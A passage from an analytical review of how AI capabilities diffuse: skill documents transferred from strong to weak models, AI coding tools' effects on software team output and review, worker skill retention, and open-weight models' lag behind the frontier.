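With the library, Qwen3.5-9B completed only three more of the 134 tasks than GPT-4o did without it, and GPT-4o with its own library completed one more than Qwen3.5-9B. GPT-4o is much older, so this is a case of an old, large model helping a newer, small one. Without the library, Qwen3.5-9B scored lower than the smaller Qwen3.5-4B, which suggests that something other than ability, such as a poor harness, was holding it back.

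On ALFWorld, the model only has to choose one of the functions and fill in the name of an object. When GPT-4o used them, each call carried out 5.6 basic actions on average and up to 33, and no call failed. Websites are less regular, and on WebArena 21.5% of calls failed. Guo and colleagues limit their claims to tasks with a repeatable procedure and expect no benefit for tasks like writing an essay.

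They also tried replacing the functions with descriptions in plain language, which lowered GPT-4o's score on ALFWorld by only 2.3 points. But GPT-4o hardly needed the library, so this is weak evidence about how well Qwen would do with prose. *WikiSkill* (Tang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2026) offers a rough comparison. It also tested Qwen3.5-9B on ALFWorld, but in a different set-up and with written instructions. The model scored 63.4% with a document it had developed itself and 70.2% with one developed by the larger Qwen3.6-27B, which is an improvement but still far below 98.5%.

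### Documents developed on GPT-5.4

Yang and colleagues tested whether a document that helps one model also helps a smaller one. They developed the documents using GPT-5.4's attempts and gave them unchanged to GPT-5.4 mini and nano. The tests included SpreadsheetBench, which contains real requests to edit workbooks, and LiveMathematicianBench, which has multiple-choice questions about theorems.

| Test | Model | No document | GPT-5.4's document | Document developed on the model itself |
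|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | GPT-5.4 mini | 36.1% | 45.5% | 47.5% |
| SpreadsheetBench | GPT-5.4 nano | 23.5% | 26.5% | 42.5% |
| LiveMathematicianBench | GPT-5.4 mini | 14.7% | 19.2% | 32.8% |
| LiveMathematicianBench | GPT-5.4 nano | 23.2% | 28.8% | 27.2% |

Every transfer helped, by between 3.0 and 9.4 percentage points. The paper highlights the first row, where GPT-5.4's document gave mini 82% of the gain that mini got from its own document. The share was 16% for nano on the same test and 25% for mini on the theorem questions, so in those two cases most of the value came from studying the mistakes of the particular model that would use the document. On the theorem questions, nano did slightly better with the borrowed document than with its own.

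### Steps that a strong model takes unprompted

A skill can also make a weaker model worse. In *Skill Transfer* (2026), Lan, Wang and colleagues gave weaker models published skills that had helped a strong model. In six of eight combinations of model and test, the weaker model did worse than with no skill. Anthropic's official spreadsheet skill raised GPT-5.4's score on SpreadsheetBench from 59.0% to 67.5% but lowered GPT-5.4 mini's from 48.0% to 39.5%.

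Their explanation is that the skills don't state every step. GPT-5.4 inspects a workbook before editing it and checks the result afterwards, whether or not the instructions say to. In one run, GPT-4.1 mini recalculated the workbook, found no errors and treated the edit as successful without reopening the file to check the cells it had changed.

To repair a skill, Lan and colleagues run the strong and the weak model on the same training tasks, keeping only tasks that the strong model can solve. Another model converts each run into a list of steps, giving each step a general role, such as setup, execution or validation, and a specific name. An author model compares the lists and rewrites the skill to require what the weak model left out. They measure how far apart two runs are by a normalised edit distance:

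$$\widehat{\text{GED}} = \frac{\text{cost of the cheapest alignment}}{m+n}$$

Here $m$ and $n$ are the numbers of steps in the two runs. A step with no partner adds a penalty of 1. A matched pair adds no penalty if role and name both agree, 0.5 if only the role does, 0.75 if only the name does, and 1 if neither does. Suppose the strong model sets up, edits, checks and saves, while the weak model sets up, edits by a different method and saves. The penalty is 0.5 for the edit and 1 for the missing check, so the distance is 1.5/7, or about 0.21.

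The table also includes EvoSkill, an earlier method in which the model writing the instructions sees only the weak model's failures. OfficeQA asks for figures from old US Treasury bulletins, and DABench asks questions about data files.

| Model | Test | No skill | Original skill | EvoSkill | Rewritten using the strong model's runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | SpreadsheetBench | 15.5% | 25.5% | 36.5% | 48.5% |
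| GPT-4.1 mini | OfficeQA | 17.1% | 8.6% | 14.3% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | DABench | 74.7% | 68.7% | 79.3% | 80.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | SpreadsheetBench | 48.0% | 39.5% | 50.0% | 51.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | OfficeQA | 21.4% | 14.3% | 27.1% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | DABench | 77.3% | 81.3% | 86.0% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | SpreadsheetBench | 22.0% | 15.5% | 17.0% | 26.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | DABench | 19.3% | 7.3% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

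The rewritten skill beat the original by 4.7 to 23.0 percentage points, but part of that gain comes from undoing harm the original did. Compared with using no skill, the median gain is 5 points, and GPT-4.1 mini's 33-point gain on spreadsheets is a clear outlier. Lan and colleagues add that rewriting mainly fixes procedural failures. If the weak model can't do a step at all, spelling it out is unlikely to help much.

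They also argue that the gains come from the weak model following a procedure closer to the strong one's, because the distance between the two usually fell as scores rose. However, the original spreadsheet skill cut the distance for GPT-5.4 mini from 0.227 to 0.111, while its score fell by 8.5 points. Some of that drop in distance may be automatic, since opening the skill counts as a step. Still, a weak model can evidently follow much the same sequence of steps as a strong one and get the wrong answer.

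A better document also doesn't necessarily help the weaker model catch up. GPT-5.4 improved too when it used the spreadsheet skill rewritten for GPT-5.4 mini, reaching 81.3%, and its lead over mini grew from 11 points without any skill to about 30 with the rewritten one. In the same comparison for GPT-4.1 mini, however, the gap narrowed from 43.5 points to 28.

### Finding the document and sticking to it

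The models that most need help may be the least able to use it. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates the ability to write a useful update from the ability to benefit from one. It pairs author models, which write the updates, with working models, which use them, in many combinations on three tests: SWE-bench Verified, MCP-Atlas (requests that need several calls to real online services) and SkillsBench (86 varied tasks). The gain reported for each working model is its best with any of three authors, which makes all the gains look slightly larger than they are.

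On SWE-bench Verified, mid-strength models gained the most percentage points. Qwen3-235B rose by 19.3 points from 20.7%, and GPT-OSS-120B by 15.8 from 26.2%. The weaker Qwen3-32B rose by 4.4 points and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6 by 2.6. In relative terms, though, Qwen3-32B gained the most, more than doubling its starting score of 3.6%. Lin and colleagues attribute the small gains at the top to a ceiling, but Claude Haiku 4.5 improved by only 2.4 points from 66.0%, a score that left plenty of room for improvement.

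For the weaker models, they looked at how the models used their skills on SkillsBench, where a model has to load a skill before it can read it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged whether each run followed the skill after loading it, without seeing the models' names.

| Working model | Runs that loaded a skill | Of those, runs that followed it | Gain on SkillsBench (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 25% | 14% | 5.8 |
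| GPT-OSS-120B | 45% | 44% | 7.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% | 60% | 15.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 96% | 35% | 1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% | 73% | 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96% | 76% | 5.8 |

In one failed run, Qwen3-32B picked the right skill but put the request to load it in the same message as its analysis and plan. The harness accepted only requests sent on their own, so the skill never loaded. In another, the skill listed several ways to turn an essay into speech, to be tried in order. Qwen3-32B tried the first, got a "file not found" error, never tried the others and declared the task complete. Its adherence to the skill also fell over a run, from a score of 0.52 just after loading to 0.13 at the end, while Opus 4.6's fell only from 0.89 to 0.80.

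These failures don't explain the gains very well. Qwen3-32B loaded and followed a skill in fewer than 4% of its runs, yet its score rose by 5.8 points, as much as Opus 4.6's. With 86 tasks, 5.8 points is five tasks, so chance probably plays a large part.

The experiments disagree partly because they present the skill in different forms. Yang and colleagues put the whole document in the prompt, so a weak model can't fail to load it. GPT-5.4 nano gained 26.7 points on average across their six tests, slightly more than GPT-5.5's 23.5. Guo and colleagues went further and put the steps in code, so the model doesn't have to remember them. Lin and colleagues' set-up is the hardest for weak models, which must both load the text and follow it over many steps.

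Loading can't be the whole explanation, though. Tang and colleagues also put the full text in the prompt, and the larger Qwen models gained more in that test: 12.3 for the 4B model, 17.5 for the 9B and 23.9 for the 27B. They write these gains as percentages, but they must be percentage points, because otherwise the 9B model would have started out ahead of the 27B. Each model developed its own instructions in that comparison, so the larger ones may have written better instructions, followed them better, or both.

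### A 9B author and Claude Opus 4.6

Lin and colleagues then kept the working models fixed and changed which model wrote the instructions. They averaged the gains of three working models: Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-235B.

| Test | Gain with Qwen3.5-9B as author (points) | Gain with Opus 4.6 as author (points) | Range across seven authors (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 6.8 | 7.4 | 5.9 to 8.2 |
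| MCP-Atlas | 1.0 | 3.6 | 0.6 to 3.6 |
| SkillsBench | 3.8 | 2.3 | 0.7 to 3.8 |

The paper concludes that a model's ability hardly affects how useful its updates are, since the gains from the best and worst update writers never differ by more than 3.1 points. That matches the results on SWE-bench Verified, where every model's updates produced a similar gain. But on MCP-Atlas, the gap between the best and worst writers is nearly as large as the biggest gain, and Opus 4.6's updates produced more than three times the gain of the 9B model's. On SkillsBench, the differences amount to a few tasks.

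On one task, a small model wrote instructions that worked as well as a larger model's. Opus 4.6 had to write a program that counts events in a data stream, and it left out a filter. Qwen3.5-9B and Opus 4.6 each wrote a skill after reading the records of earlier attempts. Both skills contained the same five steps, including the filter, and Opus 4.6 solved the task with either one. A model that can read what went wrong may need little expertise of its own to write a useful skill.

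Yang and colleagues found a clearer advantage in having a strong model write the document. They ran the loop with GPT-5.5 as the author, and also with GPT-5.4 mini or nano writing its own document. With their own documents, the small models gained 56% to 74% as much as they did with GPT-5.5's. A better author therefore seems worth paying for, especially as it adds nothing to the cost of running the working model later.

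### How much of the gain comes from the stronger model?

This comparison also gives a way to divide the gain. Let $J(w,a)$ be the score of working model $w$ with a document by author $a$, and $J(w,0)$ its score without one. If $s$ is the stronger model, then

$$J(w,s)-J(w,0) = \big[J(w,w)-J(w,0)\big] + \big[J(w,s)-J(w,w)\big]$$

The first bracket is what the working model gains by running the loop on its own, and the second is what the stronger author adds. Only the second is diffusion. The results of Yang and colleagues and Lin and colleagues contain both numbers for a few cases:

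| Working model | Stronger author | Test | Gain with own document (points) | Gain with stronger author's document (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.5 | SpreadsheetBench | 7.1 | 11.4 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | GPT-5.5 | SpreadsheetBench | 11.9 | 19.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.5 | SearchQA (trivia) | 2.4 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | GPT-5.5 | SearchQA (trivia) | 14.1 | 19.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | Claude Opus 4.6 | SWE-bench Verified | 19.3 | 17.3 |
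| Qwen3-235B | Claude Opus 4.6 | MCP-Atlas | −0.7 | 4.3 |

In the first four rows, the stronger author accounts for 26% to 44% of the gain. For Qwen3-235B, it accounts for none of the gain on SWE-bench Verified and all of it on MCP-Atlas. Almost any author can produce the 19-point gain on SWE-bench Verified, so it probably comes from correcting a simple mistake the model kept making. MCP-Atlas has 220 tools to choose from, so knowing how such services work may matter more there. GPT-OSS-120B also gains more from a stronger author on MCP-Atlas, improving by 7.0 points with instructions from Opus 4.6 and 1.1 with instructions from Qwen3-235B.

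The loop can also produce large gains without a stronger model. When GPT-5.5 wrote documents for itself, its average score across the six tests rose from 58.8% to 82.3%.

A strong model can contribute its own attempts as well as its editing. Lan and colleagues' comparison with EvoSkill gives a rough estimate of how much those attempts help. Averaged over the eight combinations, EvoSkill improved on the original skill by 7.9 points, and their own method, which also uses the strong model's attempts, improved on it by 12.8. Seeing those attempts might therefore account for about two-fifths of their method's improvement. The share was 70% for the two small Qwen models and 29% for the GPT models. The two methods differ in other ways too, so the gap between them can't be attributed to the strong model's attempts alone.

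Yang and colleagues also tested the stronger model without the loop. GPT-5.5 wrote a document for each test from a short description, without seeing any attempts. These documents raised GPT-5.4 nano's average by 13.7 points, about half its gain from the full loop, and GPT-5.4 mini's by about 6 points, or two-fifths of its gain from the loop. But GPT-5.5 also gained 7.7 points from its own documents, so having a written plan seems to help even when the plan contains nothing the model didn't already know.

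Some of the knowledge in the documents is about the test itself. GPT-5.5's final spreadsheet document included a rule to write computed values into the cells instead of formulas, because the grading program reads the values. A person who knows this can write it down too. On SpreadsheetBench, a human expert's document raised GPT-5.4 nano's score from 23.5% to 41.8%, close to the 42.5% it reached after the full loop with GPT-5.5 as author. On ALFWorld, however, the expert's document lowered nano's score by 4.4 points, while the loop raised it by 35.1.

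## How do a new model's gains reach human work?

A company can copy a skill document to all its machines in seconds, but its staff have to learn what a new model is good for and then change how they work together. Most of the evidence comes from software teams, because their tools record almost every step. A programmer saves related changes as a commit and submits one or more commits as a pull request. Colleagues review the pull request before merging it into the shared code, and from time to time the team packages that code as a release for users.

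### Four changes in a software team

When engineers move from a model that can complete a few lines of code to one that can write a whole feature, they first have to learn which tasks to hand over. They learn this mostly by trial and error, because they can't tell from a benchmark score how well the model will handle their own code. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 802 developers at one software company and found large differences between projects. After adopting AI tools, developers submitted about 44% more pull requests in repositories (where each project's code is stored) created since 2022. In older repositories the increase was 12%, which was not statistically significant. An engineer who has noticed this difference will let the model write a new billing service but maintain the old one herself.

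The engineers then change how they specify and check work. An engineer writing code by hand settles many details along the way, such as what should happen if a customer's card expires halfway through a payment. If the model writes the code, she has to think of such cases beforehand or find out afterwards how the model handled them. She also has to judge code she didn't write. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) argues, without measuring this, that teams have adopted the tools faster than they have changed how they specify and verify work.

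Other changes need the whole organisation. The team needs automatic tests that catch the model's mistakes, documents that record what everyone used to just know, and rules on which code changes a person must read. Roles also change. At He and colleagues' company, managers' pull request output rose by about 86%, more than any other group's, perhaps because AI let managers who had shipped little code contribute again.

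Finally, the team may take on work it would not have attempted before. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, reports that 32% of respondents' organisations had decided against buying some software because they could build it with coding agents. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) found that generative AI leads programmers to experiment more with new libraries, which are packages of ready-made code. Studies easily miss such gains, because comparing how long a task takes with and without AI leaves out tasks that nobody did before.

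### If the team goes back to the older model

Suppose the new model becomes too expensive and the team returns to the old one. Some of what it changed still helps:

| What the team changed | Value with the older model |
|---|---|
| Which tasks it hands over | Partly lost, because the older model fails at some of them |
| How it writes specifications | Mostly kept, though tasks need splitting into smaller pieces |
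| Automatic tests and documents | Kept, and the tests have more mistakes to catch |
| Which changes skip human review | Now a risk |
| New products | Kept, but harder to maintain and extend |

Writing tests and documents is the safest use of a team's time, since they help whichever model the team uses, and even if it uses none. They can make the old model more useful than it was before the new one arrived, without any change to its weights. Much of that work would have been useful earlier, but the team had less reason to do it then.

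Review rules set for a new model can do harm if the team goes back to an older one. Suppose the team lets 100 changes a month through without anyone reading them, and 2% of the new model's changes contain a serious bug that the tests miss. The rule lets through two of these bugs a month with the new model, but eight with the older model if its rate is 8%. So the team has to undo some of its process changes before it goes back.

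All this is inferred from how the changes work. To test it, a company would have to move some teams back to the old model and compare them with teams that never used the new one.

### Why work changes more slowly than models

A team may be able to switch models by editing one line in a settings file, but it learns when to trust the new model only as mistakes surface, and a poor design decision may go unnoticed for months. The team also can't sensibly decide which changes need human review until it knows what the model gets wrong. Meanwhile, new models keep coming out. In June 2025, the chief technology officer at He and colleagues' company asked staff to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. They reached the target in April 2026, and three new frontier models had come out in those ten months.

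Even when the changes are going well, statistics may not show it. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) explain why in *The Productivity J-Curve*. A general-purpose technology requires investment in new processes and skills, which national accounts measure badly. At first, people spend time on work the accounts don't count as output, so measured productivity growth is too low. Later, firms benefit from assets the accounts never recorded, and measured growth is too high. On a chart, measured productivity dips and then climbs, like a J.

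A hypothetical team ships 100 features a year. In its first year with a new model it could ship 112, but it spends a fifth of its time on tests, documents and training, so it ships 90. In the second year it ships 125. Measured output falls by 10% and then rises by 39%. Counting the first year's investment as output worth the 22 features it displaced would show growth of about 12% in both years.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson applied their method to American data on computer hardware and software. After their adjustment, the level of productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than in the official figures. In the 2018 version of the paper, they described the effect of AI-related investment as small but growing. Because the main estimate is about earlier computing, it supports the mechanism more than any particular forecast for language models.

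Some early losses from adopting AI are real. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses Census Bureau data on American manufacturers for 2017 and 2021, before generative AI was widespread. Firms that adopted industrial AI accumulated more half-finished goods, bought more robots and shed workers, and their productivity fell at first. Early adopters that got through the initial losses later grew faster on average, but a manager deciding whether to adopt can't know in advance whether the firm will get through them.

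The dip is harder to find in software. At He and colleagues' company, pull requests per developer rose by about 12% on adoption and kept rising. Pull request counts don't include time spent learning and reviewing, so there may have been a dip that they missed. LeadDev's *AI productivity gains are closer to 10% than 10x* (2026), a sponsored article by the software-measurement company DX, claims that every group of developers goes through a J-curve when first learning the tools, but gives no figures.

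### When coding is 16% of the job

A simpler explanation for modest gains is that engineers spend most of their time on other things. DX estimates that coding takes up about 16% of it, and meetings, planning, review and operations are among the rest. Let $s$ be the share of time spent on coding and $k$ the factor by which AI speeds it up. If every piece of finished work still needs the same amount of everything else, output rises by a factor of

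$$\frac{1}{(1-s)+s/k}$$

With $s = 0.16$, this gives:

| Coding becomes | Output rises by |
|---|---|
| 2 times faster | 8.7% |
| 5 times faster | 14.7% |
| 10 times faster | 16.8% |
| instant | 19.0% |

Going from twice as fast to ten times as fast would be a very large advance in a model, but it adds only eight percentage points. The last row shows the limit, $1/(1-s)$, which no coding model can exceed by coding alone.

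DX, which sells a way to measure AI use and developer output, examined more than 400 companies between November 2024 and February 2026. Use of AI tools rose by 65% on average, while the median company's pull requests per developer rose by 7.76%, about what the formula gives if coding becomes twice as fast. The match may be a coincidence, because DX doesn't report how much faster coding became or what happened at companies that didn't increase their use of AI.

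The limit no longer applies once AI also helps with the other 84%. If coding becomes twice as fast and everything else takes a quarter less time, output rises by 41%, more than double the gain from instant coding. A team can also save time by skipping some of the other work. So a company that doubles its output must have done more than speed up its coding.

### How one company doubled its pull requests

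The company that He and colleagues studied doubled its output, at least as measured by pull requests. Their data cover 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. That increase includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company. To isolate the effect of AI, they compared each developer's output before and after adoption, and used developers whose AI use didn't change in the same months to account for company-wide trends. Their main estimate is that adopting AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46.

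Even this is uncertain, since developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it. Two statistical methods designed for staggered adoption estimated average effects of only 14% and 18%, and the 18% estimate was not statistically significant. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use. They also consider their results an upper bound for the industry, because the company did not limit spending on AI tools and had many new repositories. DX's article reports a gain of about 44% at the 90th percentile of its companies.

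The target for pull requests doesn't seem to have led developers to split their work into smaller ones, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold and new features 2.1-fold, but without the company's issue tracker, He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old bugs or ones that AI had introduced.

The clearest bottleneck was review. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The company handled the extra reviewing mostly with software. The share of pull requests reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share reviewed by any person fell from 89% to 68%. The share on which a person wrote a review comment fell from 39% to 21%.

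The number of pull requests with no human reviewer grew faster than these percentages because the total was also growing. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were later 310, and the number with no human reviewer rose from about 11 to about 99, a ninefold increase. The typical reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, so most of the extra human reviews were approvals without comment.

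Part of the increase in output may therefore have come from checking each change less. It's too early to tell whether that saved work or only postponed it. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones didn't rise, which counts against a sudden collapse in quality, but code that is hard to maintain can take years to cause trouble. Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without explicit review, and that those from developers with little ownership of the code got through faster than those from core members.

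The extra output also cost money. Monthly spending on Claude Code, the company's main AI coding tool, rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Over the same period, spending per pull request rose from less than $2 to roughly $19.

### From commits to releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured output at stages closer to the user. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main platform for sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from exactly a year earlier, because a comparison developer from the same year might have been using AI without leaving a public trace. The table shows the change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

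| Output | Autocomplete | Agents that work alongside the developer | Agents that work alone | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not measured | 30% |

The paper's headline increases of 180% in coding activity and 30% in releases come from the last column. That column adds up estimates from different groups of developers, since the autocomplete users adopted their tool in 2022 and the agent users adopted theirs in 2025. It also averages each person's percentage change, so someone who goes from one commit a week to three counts as much as someone who goes from 20 to 60. For the agents that work alongside the developer, commits rose by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among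 the most active quarter.

The 30% figure for releases is the least reliable. It covers only developers who had published a release shortly before adopting the tool, a small minority of the sample. Among agent users, releases rose by 29% with Claude Code, but by only about 1% with GitHub's agent and 0.2% with OpenAI's Codex. The finding that releases rose less than commits still looks reliable, because the pattern appears for each of these tools.

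Demirer and colleagues explain the fall with a chain of stages, in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort. If output at one stage rises by a factor $G_{s-1}$ and human effort at the next stage stays the same, output there rises by

$$G_s = \left[\theta\, G_{s-1}^{\rho} + (1-\theta)\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

Here $\theta$ is the weight on the previous stage's output, and $\sigma$, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of that output can make up for less human effort. The values that best fit the autocomplete results are $\theta = 0.75$ and $\sigma = 0.25$, which give $\rho = -3$. Given 228% more lines of code, the formula predicts 55% more files changed, 30% more commits, 19% more pull requests, 13% more projects and 9% more releases. The last figure is close to the observed 10%, though Demirer and colleagues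 chose the two values to fit these results.

With the same values, an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9.5%. Autocomplete had already provided nearly all the benefit of writing code faster. Agents did better because they also helped with later stages, such as preparing commits and pull requests. The formula underestimates the gain in one respect, since engineers who write code faster can spend some of the time they save reviewing it.

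More app releases don't necessarily mean more use. New iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but total ratings for new apps in their first three months stayed roughly flat. The share of new apps that got fewer than ten ratings in that time rose from about 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps are worse or people have no more attention to give them.

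### Did the developers learn, or did the models improve?

Both studies found that gains grew over time, but they explain this differently. At He and colleagues' company, three months after adoption, a developer's output was 1.51 times its earlier level. It was 1.55 times that level after six months and 1.99 times after nine. He and colleagues attribute much of the gain to accumulated use. They admit that they can't separate this from the effect of better models, because when they tested a made-up model release in August 2025, its estimated effect was as large as those of the real releases.

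Demirer and colleagues think most of the gain came from the models. Among people who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks, the gain leveled off under Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, then rose sharply when Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. Autocomplete users, whose model didn't change during the study, showed no such rise.

Gradual learning doesn't easily explain a jump that coincides with a release. But the comparison with autocomplete is weaker than it looks, because engineers have much less to learn about accepting or rejecting a suggested line than about directing an agent. The data also end only weeks after Opus 4.5 appeared. If the models account for most of the growth, a team that went back to the older model would lose most of its recent gains, even if its engineers had become much more experienced.

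### Adoption by firms

Most organisations are at an earlier stage than the company He and colleagues studied. In the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, the share of businesses using AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to 9.7% in August 2025. The Bureau later widened the question to cover any business function, which gives higher figures, so later results aren't comparable with these.

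McKinsey's figures are much higher. In its survey of 1,719 people in May and June 2026, nearly nine in ten said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one function. More than a third of respondents worked for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue, whereas most American businesses are small. One employee's answer also represents a whole organisation, which needs to use AI regularly in only one function to count.

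The share of the large organisations scaling up AI agents beyond experiments and pilots rose from 27% in 2025 to 40% in 2026, while the share of smaller ones stayed at 22%. Yet in both years only about 37% of all respondents said AI had contributed at all to operating profit, even though 80% said it made them personally more productive. We would expect this pattern from either a J-curve or a bottleneck, and we can't distinguish them using this survey.

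Tinkoff and colleagues define "high performers" as the 92 respondents who attributed at least 5% of operating profit to AI and called its value significant. They emphasise that nearly three-quarters of this group had fundamentally redesigned workflows around AI, compared with a quarter of the rest. But only about one in six of the roughly 425 respondents who reported a redesign was a high performer. That is still far higher than the one in 45 among those who reported none, but firms that already profit from AI may also have more money and more reason to redesign their work.

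### What workers keep when the AI is switched off

Outages are a good test of what people learn from a model. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents whose company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies during chats. With the assistant, agents resolved about 15% more problems an hour on average, and new and less skilled agents gained most. When the assistant unexpectedly went down, agents who had used it for a while still handled chats faster than they had before they got it, and those who had followed its advice closely kept more of the gain.

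So they had learned something, though the outages were too short to show how long the learning would last. Much of it probably came from their colleagues, because the assistant had been developed using past chats, especially those of the best agents. It therefore spread the skill of experienced staff to newcomers.

In professional Go, the knowledge did start with a machine. Programs had become stronger than any human by 2017, and players study with them but must compete without them. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves from professional games between 1950 and 2021. They used a strong program to estimate how much each move helped or hurt the player's chances. The quality of play had changed little for decades, then rose after superhuman programs appeared. Players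 also made more moves that nobody had tried before in those positions, and these moves tended to be good. Some of the improvement may come from memorised openings, but players still had to recall them during games without a program's help.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap*, 2025) tried to extract teachable ideas directly from AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, whereas Go players had to work out for themselves what to learn. They searched AlphaZero's internal calculations for patterns that influenced its choice of moves and did not already appear in human games. They kept only patterns that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples, on the theory that a person might then learn them too. Four top grandmasters attempted a set of positions, studied AlphaZero's answers, and then attempted new positions based on the same ideas, on which all four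 did better. The study had only four players and no comparison group, so some of the improvement could be due to practice. It also didn't test whether the players won more games.

### Skills that fade or never form

Doctors who use AI to look for growths in the bowel may get worse at finding them unaided. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied examinations done without AI at four centres in Poland, before and after the centres introduced a program that highlights suspicious areas on the screen. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the program arrived and in 22.4% in the three months after. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. But if the effect is real,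 it appeared within months and in doctors who had already done thousands of these examinations.

Experimental evidence from programming suggests that AI can keep people from learning a skill in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete a task using a Python library that was new to them. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, those with the assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for those without it. The assistant didn't make them significantly faster. Participants who asked it to explain things did much better on the quiz than those who just had it write the code.

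How people used the AI seems to explain much of the difference between these studies. Support agents read each suggestion and decided whether to send it, and Go players tested themselves in games without the program. The Polish doctors could rely on the program to direct their attention, and many of Shen and Tamkin's programmers let the AI do what they were supposed to be learning to do. The comparison is loose because the studies cover different skills and periods, from a single task to several years.

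Judging code may be both the skill a software team needs most and the one most at risk. Engineers learn it largely by writing and debugging code. A junior engineer who has delegated that work from the start may be poorly prepared to review a model's output, and would have even more trouble with an older model that makes more mistakes.

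## How long does a frontier capability take to spread?

The best open-weight models of 2026 could do roughly what the best closed models could do four to eight months earlier. Published estimates of this lag range from about one month to ten, mainly because evaluators use different tests and calculate the lag differently. Most measurements cover open-weight models because anyone can run them and compare them with the frontier.

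### One model, several lags

A model's time lag is the number of months between its release and that of the first frontier model to reach its score. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applies this measure to the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a weighted average of several benchmarks. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and it scored 51. GPT-5.4 had reached that level on 5 March, so the lag is 3.4 months. The best closed model in June, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. No open-weight model had reached 60 by then, so the lag at that score was still unknown.

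Among the 23 open-weight models that beat every earlier one on this index, the lag ranged from 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3. These lags are measured on release day, when they are shortest. If two months had passed after GLM-5.2 without a better open-weight model, the lag would have grown to 5.4 months.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also tested GLM-5.2. The table below draws on AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which quotes Z.ai's claim about coding.

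| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model it matched | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's own claim for coding | between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 0.6 to 2 |
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| CAISI, cyber | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| CAISI, all subjects | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
| AISI, long simulated attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 |

GLM-5.2's release date is the same in every row, so the lags differ because of what each evaluator tested and how it judged two models to be level. A single lag figure means little unless the test is named.

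### Why eight points took only four months

Epoch AI compared open-weight and closed models on every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, not only on release days. For each day, it took the open-weight model with the highest Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) score and measured how much earlier closed models had reached that score. Open-weight models trailed by an average of four months and 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11 points. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found an average lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points.

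These figures aren't very consistent with each other. The frontier has been gaining about 15 points a year, so 8 points should take 6.4 months, and the interval of 7 to 11 points corresponds to 5.6 to 8.8 months. Epoch AI compares the 8 points to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

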